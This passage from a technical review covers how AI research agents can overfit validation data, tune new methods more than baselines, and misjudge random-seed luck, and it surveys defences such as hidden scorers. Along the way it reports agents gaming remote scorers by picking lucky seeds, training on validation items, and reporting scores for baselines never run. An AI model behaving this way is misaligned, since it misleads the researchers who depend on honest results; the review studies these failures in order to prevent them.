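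The 9 to 13 points are an upper limit on what a better choice could recover, because choosing by test score also favors programs that got lucky on the test set. Toledo and colleagues found that submitting the three programs with the best validation scores, and counting only the one with the best test score, would recover about 10 points. This method also uses the test set to choose, but only among three programs.

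Several of the researchers who called the problem overfitting later came to a different view. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIRA2* that each agent in the earlier set-up wrote its own validation procedure and could split the data differently for each version. A version could therefore win because of an easy split or a bug in the scoring code. One kind of bug gave a version a perfect validation score whatever the data, and no correctly scored version could then beat it.

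To test this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues split the data once, hid the validation labels from the agents and scored every version with the same outside code. With these measures, the agent's average percentile rank among the human contestants was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72, compared with 56.8 and 56.3 without them. (These figures come from the results table and imply gains of 15 and 20 points; the paper's text gives 13 and 18.) The researchers also reserved a separate set for choosing the final program, but this worked hardly any better than choosing on the data that had guided the search. If the agents had been fitting their programs closely to the search data, using the separate set should have led to noticeably better choices. The researchers conclude that inconsistent scoring had caused the earlier decline, but allow that true overfitting may appear once agents get more compute.

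The two explanations overlap. An agent that keeps a version because it was scored on an easy split is also picking the best of many noisy scores, and the noise is larger because each version was scored on different items. On a fixed set, the versions share much of their error, and the shared part does not affect their ranking. Reusing one set can therefore be better for choosing between versions than drawing a new one each time, but it makes the winner's own score unreliable. Hu and Tang tried drawing new selection items in every round, in one setting with three runs, and the final result did not improve.

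Their instruction-rewriting loops, with hypotheses written down before the first of 336 runs, show most clearly how a small set becomes less reliable with reuse. Selecting on 16 items inflated the final score far more than selecting on 256, and in some cases it also led to smaller gains on fresh items. On a question-classification task, a small Qwen model gained 13.7 points on fresh items with selection on 16 items and 24.2 points with selection on 256. On school mathematics, the larger set made no detectable difference, perhaps because no loop there gained more than about three points.

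The gap between reported and real gains matters most when there is little left to gain. Hu and Tang restarted a newer model from an instruction that already worked well. With 16 items, the loops' reported gains were 12.5 points on question classification and 14.1 on sorting bank customers' queries, but accuracy on fresh items changed by −2.2 and 0.0. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the gains on fresh items were 4.3 and 1.8. GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, did no better with few items. Its reported gain on the bank queries was 18.8 points, but its real gain was about 1.

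Hu and Tang tested three more cautious rules for accepting changes, and over whole runs with reused items, none beat simply keeping any change that scored better. The three were a significance test, a rule calibrated on earlier runs, and a rule that picked the best candidate on half the items and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Such rules did make better single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the calibrated rule finished 2.1 points behind the simple rule and the split rule 1.6 points behind, though both differences could be due to chance. On question classification, the significance test scored 7 to 12 points lower than the simple rule because it rejected too many good changes.

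Hu and Tang suggest that plain keep-if-better becomes stricter on its own as the run goes on, because a version that won partly by luck has a score that later versions, without the same luck, will struggle to beat. An extra hurdle would then mostly block real improvements. Consistent with this, later acceptances in their data overstated their gains by less than the theory for fresh items implied (5.2 points against 9.7 with 16 items), but Hu and Tang did not isolate the cause.

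The same problem occurs in working projects. *Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a team of agents that ran about 10,000 experiments in 20 days to build a program for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an eight-player card game. The best of many saved versions looked 1.2 to 2.1 points better on the simulated games used to choose it, but was 0.7 points worse on new ones. The system now delivers a version only after checking it on new games. The project also had a simpler and much larger leak. A look-ahead search ran on copies of games in progress, and the copies included the state of the random-number generator, so its simulations used the same random outcomes as the real games. This appeared to raise the rate of first places by 23.6 points, but fixing the leak removed the gain. An agent checking for subtle reuse should probably look for plain bugs first.

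### Why heavy reuse often does little harm

Researchers have compared models on the same few test sets for years, and the results have remained fairly reliable. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) describes two 2019 studies of this. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures. Models scored clearly lower on the new images, but improvements on the old images largely carried over. If researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test sets, those improvements should have vanished. Roelofs and colleagues looked at more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and compared the public leaderboard, which contestants could see as they worked, with the final ranking on separate data. They found little sign of substantial overfitting.

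Part of the explanation is that competing models tend to give the same answers, as Mania and colleagues (2019) showed. This makes the models' errors correlate, so choosing the best scorer overfits the data less. Bertran and colleagues add that successful methods have short descriptions. An agent may see hundreds of validation scores, but the method it settles on can often be described by just its model type, optimizer, batch size and training schedule. That description is too short to encode the quirks of 5,000 particular items.

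There is a precise version of this argument. Suppose the validation data can affect the final model only by picking out one of M descriptions, all fixed beforehand. For any single model, a large gap between its score on n items and its true accuracy is very unlikely. If M is not too large, it is still unlikely that any of the M models has such a gap. With probability at least 1 − δ, every gap is at most

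√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

The limit grows slowly with M because M enters the formula only through its logarithm. With 5,000 items and δ = 0.05, the limit is 2.9 points for 100 possible models and 4.5 points for 14 million. The answer-sheet trick needs a long description because each of its 100 sheets may or may not need reversing, so M is 2¹⁰⁰. For 1,000 items, the limit is then 19 points, and the trick produces a gap of about 10.

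Bertran and colleagues tested whether agents' methods are this short. A Claude Opus agent worked on eight tasks, including census data, image classification and language-model training, for up to several hundred rounds each. At each new best score, another instance of Claude summarised the method in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third instance tried to rebuild the model from the summary and the training data, without the validation data or the first agent's code. With 32 tokens, it came within 5% of the first agent's score, or beat it, for 38 of 41 new best scores. With an empty summary, it only matched the first agent's initial attempt. In one language-modelling run, the method had about 30 non-default settings, and 16 tokens were enough to convey it, but 8 were too few.

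The theory also implies that gains from exploiting the validation data should be lost in the summary. To check this, the researchers gave agents the validation items and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. The agents did so, often by training on those items. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agent had not seen. Rebuilding from a summary of up to 128 tokens failed at all 38 of these checkpoints and at only 6 of the other 64, so it worked well as a test for gross cheating.

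It is weaker as evidence for the theory, because the agent that did the rebuilding had no validation items to train on and could hardly have reproduced the cheat from any summary of reasonable length. The experiments also could not detect the ordinary winner's curse. At 90% accuracy, "within 5%" allows a difference of 4.5 points, while the best of 100 equally good versions on 5,000 items would score only about half a point too high if errors correlate at 0.8. The formula alone is not very reassuring either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 32-token summary and 5,000 items, the limit is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is loose, since the summaries come from a much smaller stock of phrases. The better evidence is that validation scores stayed close to scores on unseen data for all eight tasks.

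### When reuse becomes harmful

The two groups of studies differ mostly in how many items they used. Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 validation items for every task in their ordinary runs, while Hu and Tang used as few as 16. The next table shows the expected inflation in the best score among many equally good versions, assuming 80% accuracy and errors that correlate at 0.8 between versions.

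| Held-out items | Best of 10 versions | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 points | 4.5 points | 5.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 50,000 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

Making a hundred times as many attempts roughly doubles the inflation, while using a hundred times as many items divides it by ten. This is why a large benchmark can stay reliable through years of use, while a small one can mislead an agent in an afternoon. How much the inflation matters depends on the size of the gain, since 1.4 points is a small part of a ten-point gain but enough to explain all of a one-point gain.

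Hu and Tang's loops also show that limiting feedback is not enough to protect a small set. In their main study, the model that wrote new instructions never saw the selection items or the scores. The items affected it only through which instruction the loop kept each round, either the old one or one of four new ones. Over 20 rounds, that allows 5²⁰ histories. With 16 items, the formula above gives a limit on inflation of more than 100 points, which rules nothing out. With 256 items, the limit is 26 points, and the actual inflation was 1 to 5. The description-length argument and the winner's curse are therefore compatible, because short descriptions protect a held-out set only if it has enough items.

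Reuse is also riskier when the agent can see individual items, because it can then write code for particular cases, as Codex did with the Quran verses. Such a program can be right on every validation item and useless on other data, so the usual formulas for choosing among versions no longer apply. Even a set of 50,000 items protects against this less than one would expect from its size.

An early user asked Karpathy whether so many autoresearch experiments would "spoil" the validation set. VentureBeat prints the question next to Karpathy's reply that the gains are "real and substantial", but he was answering another user, who had asked whether the fall in the score was noticeable. *Auto-research*, a personal blog post by adlrocha, reports that Karpathy acknowledged the risk of overfitting in the same discussion. It also reports that some gains from one session did not reappear in the next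 and that Karpathy called such results "fragile".

When gains from autoresearch fail to reappear, luck in the individual five-minute runs seems a likelier reason than overfitting to the validation text. Validation sets for language models tend to be large (Bertran and colleagues used five million tokens), and the agent changes general settings, which have short descriptions. Even for the changes that also worked on larger models, only a score on new text would show that they did not depend on the validation text.

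### Protecting held-out data, and what it costs

The most useful protection is to score the agent's work in an environment it cannot access. In Hambardzumyan and colleagues' system, the agent submits a finished program, a separate environment runs it on the hidden data, and the agent gets back one number. This stops the agent from reading labels, writing its own scoring code or changing the split, but it leaves less data for training. The agent trains on 80% of the labelled examples, another 10% guide the search and the last 10% decide the final choice. The system does not retrain the chosen model on all the labelled data afterwards. Its results were still competitive with those of agents that could train on all the data, so the tradeoff seems worthwhile, at least when labels are not scarce.

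An agent can fit its work to the scores even when the labels are hidden. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. They measured how much of the performance gap each method closed between the weak model and the strong model trained on correct labels. The agents could submit predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked. After 800 combined hours, their best method closed 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for the best method that two researchers had tuned in seven days. But the agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, such as using repeated submissions to pick random seeds that happened to score well.

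Results were more modest in other tests. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new datasets. The better one worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. At production scale, one of the agents' top methods improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise, though the researchers suspect they applied it poorly. Either way, the 97%, which came from a remote scorer that the agents could query without limit, was not a good predictor of how their methods would perform in new settings.

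Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of queries suppressed the cheating only when agents were held to about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. The table above suggests that a limit also does little against honest selection, since cutting 1,000 attempts to 100 lowers the inflation by less than a quarter. A limit works much better against tricks that combine scores. With ten answer sheets instead of 1,000, the majority vote is right on about 53% of the items instead of 79%.

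Another option is to reveal less per query. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards in 2015. The scorer stores the best result so far and publishes a new, rounded score only when a submission beats it. The version that Bertran and colleagues used reports only whether a submission beats the best so far. This defeats the answer-sheet trick because most random sheets do not beat the running best, and the program cannot find out which of those to reverse.

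With the Ladder, an agent can't tell whether a rejected model fell just short or did much worse. Even so, on all eight tasks in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores. The guarantee covers only a set number of queries and improvements, 50 and 7 in their experiments, after which the run must end. An overnight autoresearch run makes more than twice as many queries. With 5,000 items, the basic formula guarantees that the first accepted model's score is within 2.4 points of its true value and the seventh's within 4.7. With the review sorter's 1,000 items, the margins would be 5.3 and 10.5 points, too wide to confirm most improvements. A tighter formula for classification tasks reduced the margin to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on Bertran and colleagues' datasets, where the observed gaps were at most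 1.9 points.

None of these measures replaces a final score on items that played no part in the search. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number the loop had used on its candidates. It removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains, so although the check can expose a large false improvement, it cannot confirm that a small gain is real.

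Adding test items reduces the error in the measured gain, but slowly. The standard error is √(v/n), where n is the number of items and v is the variance across items of the difference between two versions' results. Hu and Tang saw values of v up to about 0.2. At 0.2, the standard error is 5.6 percentage points with 64 items, 2.8 with 256 and 1.4 with 1,000. Versions that agree on more items need fewer of them for the same precision. A company with 1,000 test reviews can use them all in one final check, or divide them into four sets for four checks, each with twice the standard error. If the agent goes back to editing after a disappointing result, the reviews it just used become validation data, and the next final check needs different ones.

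## Tuning the new method more than the baseline

A final score on fresh items shows whether one program beats another, but not why. If an agent spends all night tuning its new method and ten minutes tuning the baseline, the new program may score higher on any dataset even though the new method is no better than the old one.

### How uneven effort creates a gain

Suppose the film-review company's agent compares a new training method with an old one that is equally good. With either method, the sorters' true accuracy averages 88% across all reasonable configurations, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent tries 50 configurations of the new method and 3 of the old one, and keeps the best of each. By the best-of-many rule, the new method's best configuration should be about 2.25 points above average and the old method's about 0.85, so the new method appears to be 1.4 points better.

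| Configurations tried for the baseline (50 for the new method) | Expected apparent gain | Chance that the new method wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 points | 98% |
| 3 | 1.4 points | 94% |
| 10 | 0.7 points | 83% |
| 20 | 0.4 points | 71% |
| 50 | 0.0 points | 50% |

The new method's chance of winning equals its share of all the configurations tried. If the new method gets 50 configurations and the baseline gets 3, a new method that is a full point worse in every configuration would still look 0.4 points better on average.

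Some configurations really are better than others, so the gain from extra tuning persists on fresh data, unlike inflation from a reused validation set. If the company only wants a good sorter, it can deploy the winner. But it would be wrong to conclude that the new training method caused the gain, since the same tuning would have improved the old method just as much.

Effort can also be uneven outside hyperparameter tuning. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make results misleading, four of which weaken the baseline.

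| Practice | What the researcher does | Could it be an accident? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline nerfing | Tunes the baseline's training settings less | Plausibly |
| Runtime nerfing | Tunes the settings for using the trained baseline less, such as how many answers it votes over | Plausibly |
| Prompt nerfing | Puts less work into the baseline's prompts | Plausibly |
| Baseline hacking | Chooses a weak or outdated baseline | No |

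Their examples come from well-known developers. When Google launched Gemini, it compared Gemini's score on school mathematics problems, based on a majority vote over 32 answers, with a GPT-4 Turbo score from ordinary prompting with five worked examples. Anthropic compared Claude 3 with GPT-4 when the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available. The "no" in the last row seems too strict for AI agents, which might choose an old baseline simply because their training data contained more about it.

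Bugs have a similar effect. The agent suspects a bug and looks for it when the new method scores badly, but has little reason to look when the baseline does, because a low baseline score makes the new method look successful.

An agent can also skip the baseline run and copy a number from a paper. This is risky even when the paper used the same benchmark. Leech and colleagues mention that the language model Llama-65b scored about 30% lower on a standard test under one popular evaluation program than under two others, because the programs formatted the questions slightly differently. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) sensibly separates "matched baselines", which its researchers ran in the same set-up as their own system, from "contextual references", which may differ in model or scoring and only show roughly where a result stands. An agent can also use a published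 number to check its own run of the baseline. If the run falls far below that number, the agent has probably made a mistake.

### The asymmetry in a keep-if-better loop

An autoresearch agent is designed to run every experiment on the current best version of the script, so it never tunes the baseline, which is the starting version. Karpathy's overnight gain is therefore the difference between a script tuned over 126 experiments and one that had no tuning in that run.

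This is fine if the user only wants a faster training script, but it is a problem if somebody wants to know which idea produced the gain. Suppose the agent adds a new normalisation layer at edit 27, then spends 40 edits adjusting the learning rate and batch size. Some of those adjustments would have helped the old layer too. To test the new layer fairly, the agent would have to put the old one back and spend 40 edits tuning the settings for it. Removing the new layer from the final script and rerunning it would not be enough, because the agent chose all the other settings with the new layer in place.

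In this loop, the agent can also undervalue new ideas. It usually runs a new component once, with settings it tuned for the old one. If the new component needs a different learning rate, it will probably score worse than the old one and the agent will discard it. Once the agent has accepted an idea and built on it, the bias tends to reverse, and the agent overvalues the idea.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) provides some evidence on how much of an agent's gain comes from ordinary tuning. Agents tried to improve published baselines on 20 scientific benchmarks. The original papers had tuned ten of these baselines, seven with a systematic search, and had used fixed settings for the other ten. When Claude Opus 4.6 could change only hyperparameters, with the same 12 hours on eight GPUs, it recovered a small fraction of the gain it had made without that restriction. On Mars-Bench the fraction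 was about a tenth, because the unrestricted agent had replaced the main network.

That means most of the agents' gains came from more than tuning. But the Mars-Bench baseline was one of the seven that had already been tuned by systematic search, so further tuning had less room to improve it. The ten baselines with fixed settings are a harder test of whether the agents' gains are real.

### What happened when researchers retuned old baselines

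Uneven tuning was a problem long before AI agents ran experiments. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) retuned three kinds of network that predict the next word of a text. The oldest was the LSTM, a 1997 design that newer papers used as a baseline. The others were the recurrent highway network and NAS, which an automated search had designed. An automatic tuner set the hyperparameters of all three, running about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The table shows perplexity on a standard set of news text. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

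| Network (24 to 28 million weights) | Best earlier result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The old baseline went from last place to first, gaining 10.7 points from the new treatment, while the highway network gained only 3.2. Part of this came from changes to the networks themselves, but Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more. They call this "nearly unavoidable during model development", which seems right, because inventing a method means running it many times.

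In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) found much the same for generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tested 100 random configurations of each of seven variants on each of four image datasets. With enough tuning, most variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper. A "bad" variant with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They concluded that reporting only the best score is meaningless, and that papers should report the distribution of best scores for a stated budget.

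Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, gave a simple way to do this from runs a researcher has already made. Suppose a random search has tried B configurations, with validation scores v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_B. Draw n scores at random from this list, allowing repeats. The chance that all of them are at or below vᵢ is (i/B)ⁿ, so the expected best of n tries is

Σ vᵢ × [ (i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ ], summed over i from 1 to B.

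If five configurations of the review sorter score 86, 87, 88, 89 and 90, the formula gives 88.0 for one try, 88.8 for two and 89.6 for five. Plotting these values against n gives a curve that shows how performance changes with budget.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is slightly too low, because drawing with repeats can pick the same mediocre score twice. They instead average the best score over every possible set of n different trials, which gives 89.0 for two tries and 90.0 for five in the example. In one of their simulations with 25 trials, the older formula put the wrong network ahead, on average, for budgets of 20 to 25.

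With such curves, Dodge and colleagues showed that which model wins can depend on the budget. On a task that sorts film-review sentences into five grades, logistic regression, a very simple method, was expected to beat a neural network for budgets of up to about ten configurations, but the neural network won with larger budgets. They also reanalysed a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Matching the paper's published scores took about 2 random trials for the simplest baseline and 20 for the new model, and larger budgets raised every model well above its published score.

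Readers can rarely make such checks from the paper alone. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from a large natural language processing conference in 2018, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials.

### The optimizer re-evaluation

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for training language models for years, although many papers have claimed that a replacement trains them 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives and tuned all of them by the same procedure.

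At least five earlier papers took the AdamW settings for their baseline from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. For a model with 100 million weights, changing just the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could therefore have shown a twofold speed-up over this baseline without being any better than AdamW with a better learning rate.

The researchers tuned each optimizer one hyperparameter at a time, starting near the settings its inventors recommended. They tried every value on a grid for one hyperparameter, kept a new value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003, and went through all the hyperparameters repeatedly until nothing helped. For example, AdamW's loss fell from 3.298 to 3.263 after they doubled the warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises gradually, and halved the batch size. They used this procedure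 in six settings, then retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values changed with the size of the model or the amount of data. For the largest models, they extrapolated the best values from the smaller ones.

Speed-up here is the amount of data AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount another optimizer needs. If AdamW needs 1.3 billion words and the other optimizer needs 1 billion, the speed-up is 1.3.

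| Comparison | Speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|
| Typical claims in earlier papers | 1.4 to 2 |
| Largest speed-up with all optimizers tuned | 1.4 |
| Best group of optimizers, models of up to 520 million weights | about 1.3 |
| Best optimizers, models of 1.2 billion weights | about 1.1 |

The decline from 2 to 1.4 is mainly due to a better-tuned baseline, but the decline from 1.4 to 1.1 comes from larger models, with careful tuning throughout. At 1.2 billion weights, the remaining advantage did not visibly improve results on ten standard tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 66.98%. Muon-type optimizers also take up to 10% more time per step even when implemented well, which could cancel most of a 1.1-fold saving in data.

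The Soap paper had tuned AdamW separately, and its claimed speed-up of 1.4 times was among the closest to what Wen, Hall and colleagues measured. Careful tuning doesn't help much, though, if the set-up holds the baseline back. The Sophia paper had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its program did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise have been. With fully shuffled data, Sophia gave no significant speed-up for models under 500 million weights.

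Careful re-evaluations can still disagree. Semenov and colleagues published a similar comparison in the same year and found that Mars, one of the ten alternatives, beat Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues found the reverse, and they suspect that batch size explains most of the difference, since Semenov's group used much smaller batches in its most carefully tuned experiments. A matched tuning budget makes a comparison fair for the set-up tested, but the ranking may change in another.

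### Baselines in papers written by agents

There is little evidence on whether agents tune new methods more than baselines. Several studies count missing or invented baselines, but none of the studies below counts how many tuning trials an agent gave each method.

Zhang and colleagues compared the plans for their 117 agent-written papers with the experiments the agents actually ran. In 28 papers (24%), the agent had departed from its plan, for example by leaving out a baseline it had meant to run. The share was 18% for Claude Code, 21% for Codex and 33% for Kimi Code. Kimi Code sometimes reported scores for baselines it had never run. All three agents tended to compare their methods with older baselines even when their papers discussed newer ones, but the study gives no count for this.

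*FARS* (2026) describes Analemma's automated research system. Reviewers checked the system's papers against the code and logs, and 22 of 282 reviews (7.8%) mentioned an invented method or baseline. Reviewers treated 20 of the 22 as integrity violations. Some of these reviews may cover the same paper, and the counts don't separate baselines from other methods. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) found that reviewers complained of weak baseline comparisons disproportionately often in low-scoring AI-generated papers. These complaints became somewhat rarer as the system wrote more papers. The link with low scores is weak evidence, since reviewers who notice a weak baseline will give a lower score.

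Indirect evidence suggests that agents tune too little in general. AIDE is an agent that enters machine-learning competitions by writing and revising programs. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) added instructions on hyperparameter tuning, and AIDE's scores improved in seven of nine competitions, mostly where its programs had been weakest. An agent that tunes its own competition entry too little will probably tune a baseline no more thoroughly, though nobody has tested this directly. Luo and colleagues examined four ways AI scientist systems go wrong, and unequal tuning was not among them. Leech and colleagues say their list shows what can happen, not how often.

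Somebody could fill this gap cheaply by writing a program that sorts the runs in agents' logs by method and counts them.

### What equal effort could mean

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends tuning the baseline with at least as much care and compute as the new method. Leech and colleagues ask for a "similar amount" of tuning, but admit that this is difficult in practice. An agent needs a more exact rule, and each of the obvious ones is unfair in some way.

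Giving each method the same number of trials is the easiest rule to follow, but a trial of one method can take far more compute than a trial of another. In Dodge and colleagues' film-review experiment, a run of logistic regression took 1.56 seconds on a CPU, while a run of the neural network took 39 seconds on a GPU. Equal trials also favour methods with few hyperparameters, because 50 random trials cover the combinations of two hyperparameters much better than those of ten. Lucic and colleagues consider that advantage fair, since a method that is easy to tune is more useful in practice.

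Giving both methods equal compute accounts for how much compute each run uses, but it favours the method with faster code. That is usually the established one, because engineers have had years to speed it up. The rule works best when both methods use the same underlying program. For example, *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) compares ways of organising an agent's search under the same total compute budget. One rival strategy uses the whole budget on a single long run, and another splits it among four runs and keeps the best.

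An agent could instead search the same values of each hyperparameter for both methods, but this is often unfair because the best values can differ. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, worked best at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW. A grid that stopped at 0.2 would include AdamW's best value but not Lion's. Separate ranges have a problem too, because people already know where to look for good settings of a familiar method, and logs don't record that knowledge as tuning effort.

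Finally, the agent could run the baseline with its best published settings. This takes almost no extra compute, and it can be unfair to either method. Other people may have tuned a popular baseline over thousands of trials, more than any new method can match. But the settings may suit only the data they were chosen for. In Lucic and colleagues' experiments, the inventors' recommended settings were often not good enough, and some datasets had no recommended settings.

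The best compromise is probably to give both methods equal compute, with a separate search range for each and the published settings as the baseline's first trial. When the budgets can't be equal, the baseline should get more. Dodge and colleagues reason that if the method with the smaller budget wins, more tuning would only have increased its lead, but if the method with the larger budget wins, either the method or the budget could be the reason. Favoring the baseline in this way means an agent will sometimes miss a small real improvement.

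### A procedure for matched tuning

An agent could follow these steps:

1. Before running either method, write down the tuning budget for each, the ranges to search and the score that will decide the comparison.
2. Run the baseline with its published settings and check that it comes close to its published score. If it doesn't, look for the bug before going on.
3. Use the same search routine for both methods, with the same allowance for debugging and for improving prompts.
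4. Log every trial under the method it belongs to, including crashes and the runs made while inventing the new method.
5. Plot the expected best validation score against the budget for both methods, and compare the curves over the whole range.

The fourth step is the easiest to get wrong. If an agent runs 200 experiments while inventing a method and then gives the method and the baseline a "matched" search of 30 trials each, it has run 230 trials on the method and 30 on the baseline. It must either give the baseline the extra 200 or say in its report that it did not.

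Tuning both methods equally doesn't have to take more compute. In the review-sorter example, the agent made 53 runs. If it had split them almost evenly, the new method's best configuration would have been only about 0.3 points worse, and the false gain of 1.4 points would have disappeared. Luck would still affect the comparison, because with about 26 tries on each side, the gap between two equally good methods has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

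The curve should therefore have uncertainty bands. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) showed how to draw bands that contain the whole true curve with a chosen probability, and published a program that does it. They tentatively suggest calling evidence strong if the two methods' bands don't overlap for a good part of the curve, fair if each band excludes the other method's estimated curve, and weak if only one does. With 48 random trials per model, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every budget. For a different pair of models, two samples with 25 trials per model led to opposite conclusions. When one method uses more compute per trial, they advise multiplying each method's number of trials by its average compute per trial.

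These formulas assume that each trial is an independent random draw. A keep-if-better loop breaks that assumption, because each version builds on the last. The agent could use random search for the final comparison, or it could repeat the whole loop several times for each method and compare the results. Fork-and-Flush takes the second approach, with five runs of its method and eight of the single-run baseline on each task.

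A curve can also show that a lead is temporary. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports a study run by agents in which the proposed configuration of a search program was well ahead early on. A simpler control overtook it at generation 1,216 of 2,000 and stayed ahead. If the agents had stopped at generation 1,000, they would have reported the opposite result.

A rule written in advance is most useful when researchers are tempted to claim a win. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a small pilot study, compared several cooperating agents with a single agent on questions about value-added tax. The group used more text, so the researchers gave the single agent a longer prompt to match. The longer prompt raised the single agent's accuracy by at most one point, and it still scored 76.5% against the group's 83.0%. The researchers reported the comparison as inconclusive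 because their preregistered plan set a standard that a sample of 40 could not meet.

### Building the baseline separately

Some systems keep the agent that develops the new method from controlling the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' instructions separated the two only in the plan, which listed baseline experiments and main experiments as different parts. The same agent ran both, and the plan didn't prevent the missing baselines described above.

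In *MLS-Bench*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built at least three strong baselines for each of 140 research tasks before any agent started, and rejected or revised the task if a baseline failed to reproduce its published score. They also locked the shared training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, so that an agent could not win by training longer. But the agent can still adjust its own method's settings after seeing test runs, while the baselines stay fixed, so some of the tuning advantage remains.

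*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took the baselines from the code of five prize-winning or highlighted papers and removed each paper's own method. An agent built on GPT-5 beat the supplied baselines in only 1 of 15 runs. GPT-5 is an old model now, but the design is still useful because the agent had no control over how strong the baselines were. Any weakness in the original papers' baselines carries over.

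A second agent can also build the baseline from scratch. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 do this for 36 prediction tasks from deep-learning studies in leading scientific journals. Each attempt was a single script that could run for at most 30 minutes, without a graphics card or any pretrained model. The researchers scored each script on a scale where 0 is a trivial predictor, such as always guessing the average, and 1 is the published deep-learning result. The median score was 0.955, and the agent's baseline did at least as well as the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks.

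Those 12 results are informative by Dodge and colleagues' argument, because the baseline almost certainly had the smaller budget. However, the researchers could not always reconstruct a study's data exactly, and they compared their scripts with published scores instead of rerunning the original methods, so narrow wins may reflect differences in set-up. The baselines were also not always simple in the usual sense, since the agent could train small neural networks.

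In most tasks, the agent could read the score it had to match. Hiding that score would make the design stricter and would probably have little downside. When Ellington and colleagues withheld the text of the original paper on nine tasks, the median fell from 0.88 to 0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An agent can therefore build a good baseline from only the data and the scoring rule, without knowing anything about the method the baseline will be compared with.

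## How many random seeds to run and what to report

Even if an agent tunes the new method and the baseline equally, one may score higher only because it ran with a luckier seed. The agent has to decide how many seeds to give each method and which scores to report. Running ten seeds and reporting only the best score misleads readers more than running a single seed and reporting its score.

### What can change a score

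The random seed determines the initial weights, the order of the training data and often which parts of the network dropout switches off at each training step. Seed 43 is no better than seed 42 in general, so changing the seed just gives another draw from the scores the method can produce.

Other things also move the score, and extra seeds average out only some of them.

| Source of variation | What changes | What reduces its effect |
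|---|---|---|
| Seed | Initial weights and order of the data | More seeds |
| Hardware | Tiny differences in a GPU's arithmetic, even with the same seed | More runs |
| Data split | Which reviews the model trains on and which ones test it | Several splits |
| Test sample | Which reviews the company happened to collect and label | More test items |
| Implementation | How the agent turned the idea into code | Several programs written independently |

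Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared several sources of variation on five deep-learning tasks in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. The choice of training and test data generally changed the score more than the initial weights did. They also found that an experimenter who doesn't have enough compute to repeat the whole procedure, including tuning, should vary as many sources as possible between runs instead of only the initial weights.

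With a small test set, the test sample can matter more than the seed. Suppose two classifiers' accuracy on each review is averaged over infinitely many seeds, and the difference between them has a variance of 0.02 across reviews. With 1,000 test reviews, the choice of reviews alone gives the average difference a standard error of √(0.02/1,000), or 0.45 percentage points. Running another thousand seeds would not reduce this error. It would make the comparison on these 1,000 reviews more precise, but would still leave uncertain which classifier does better on reviews in general.

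### Mean, standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

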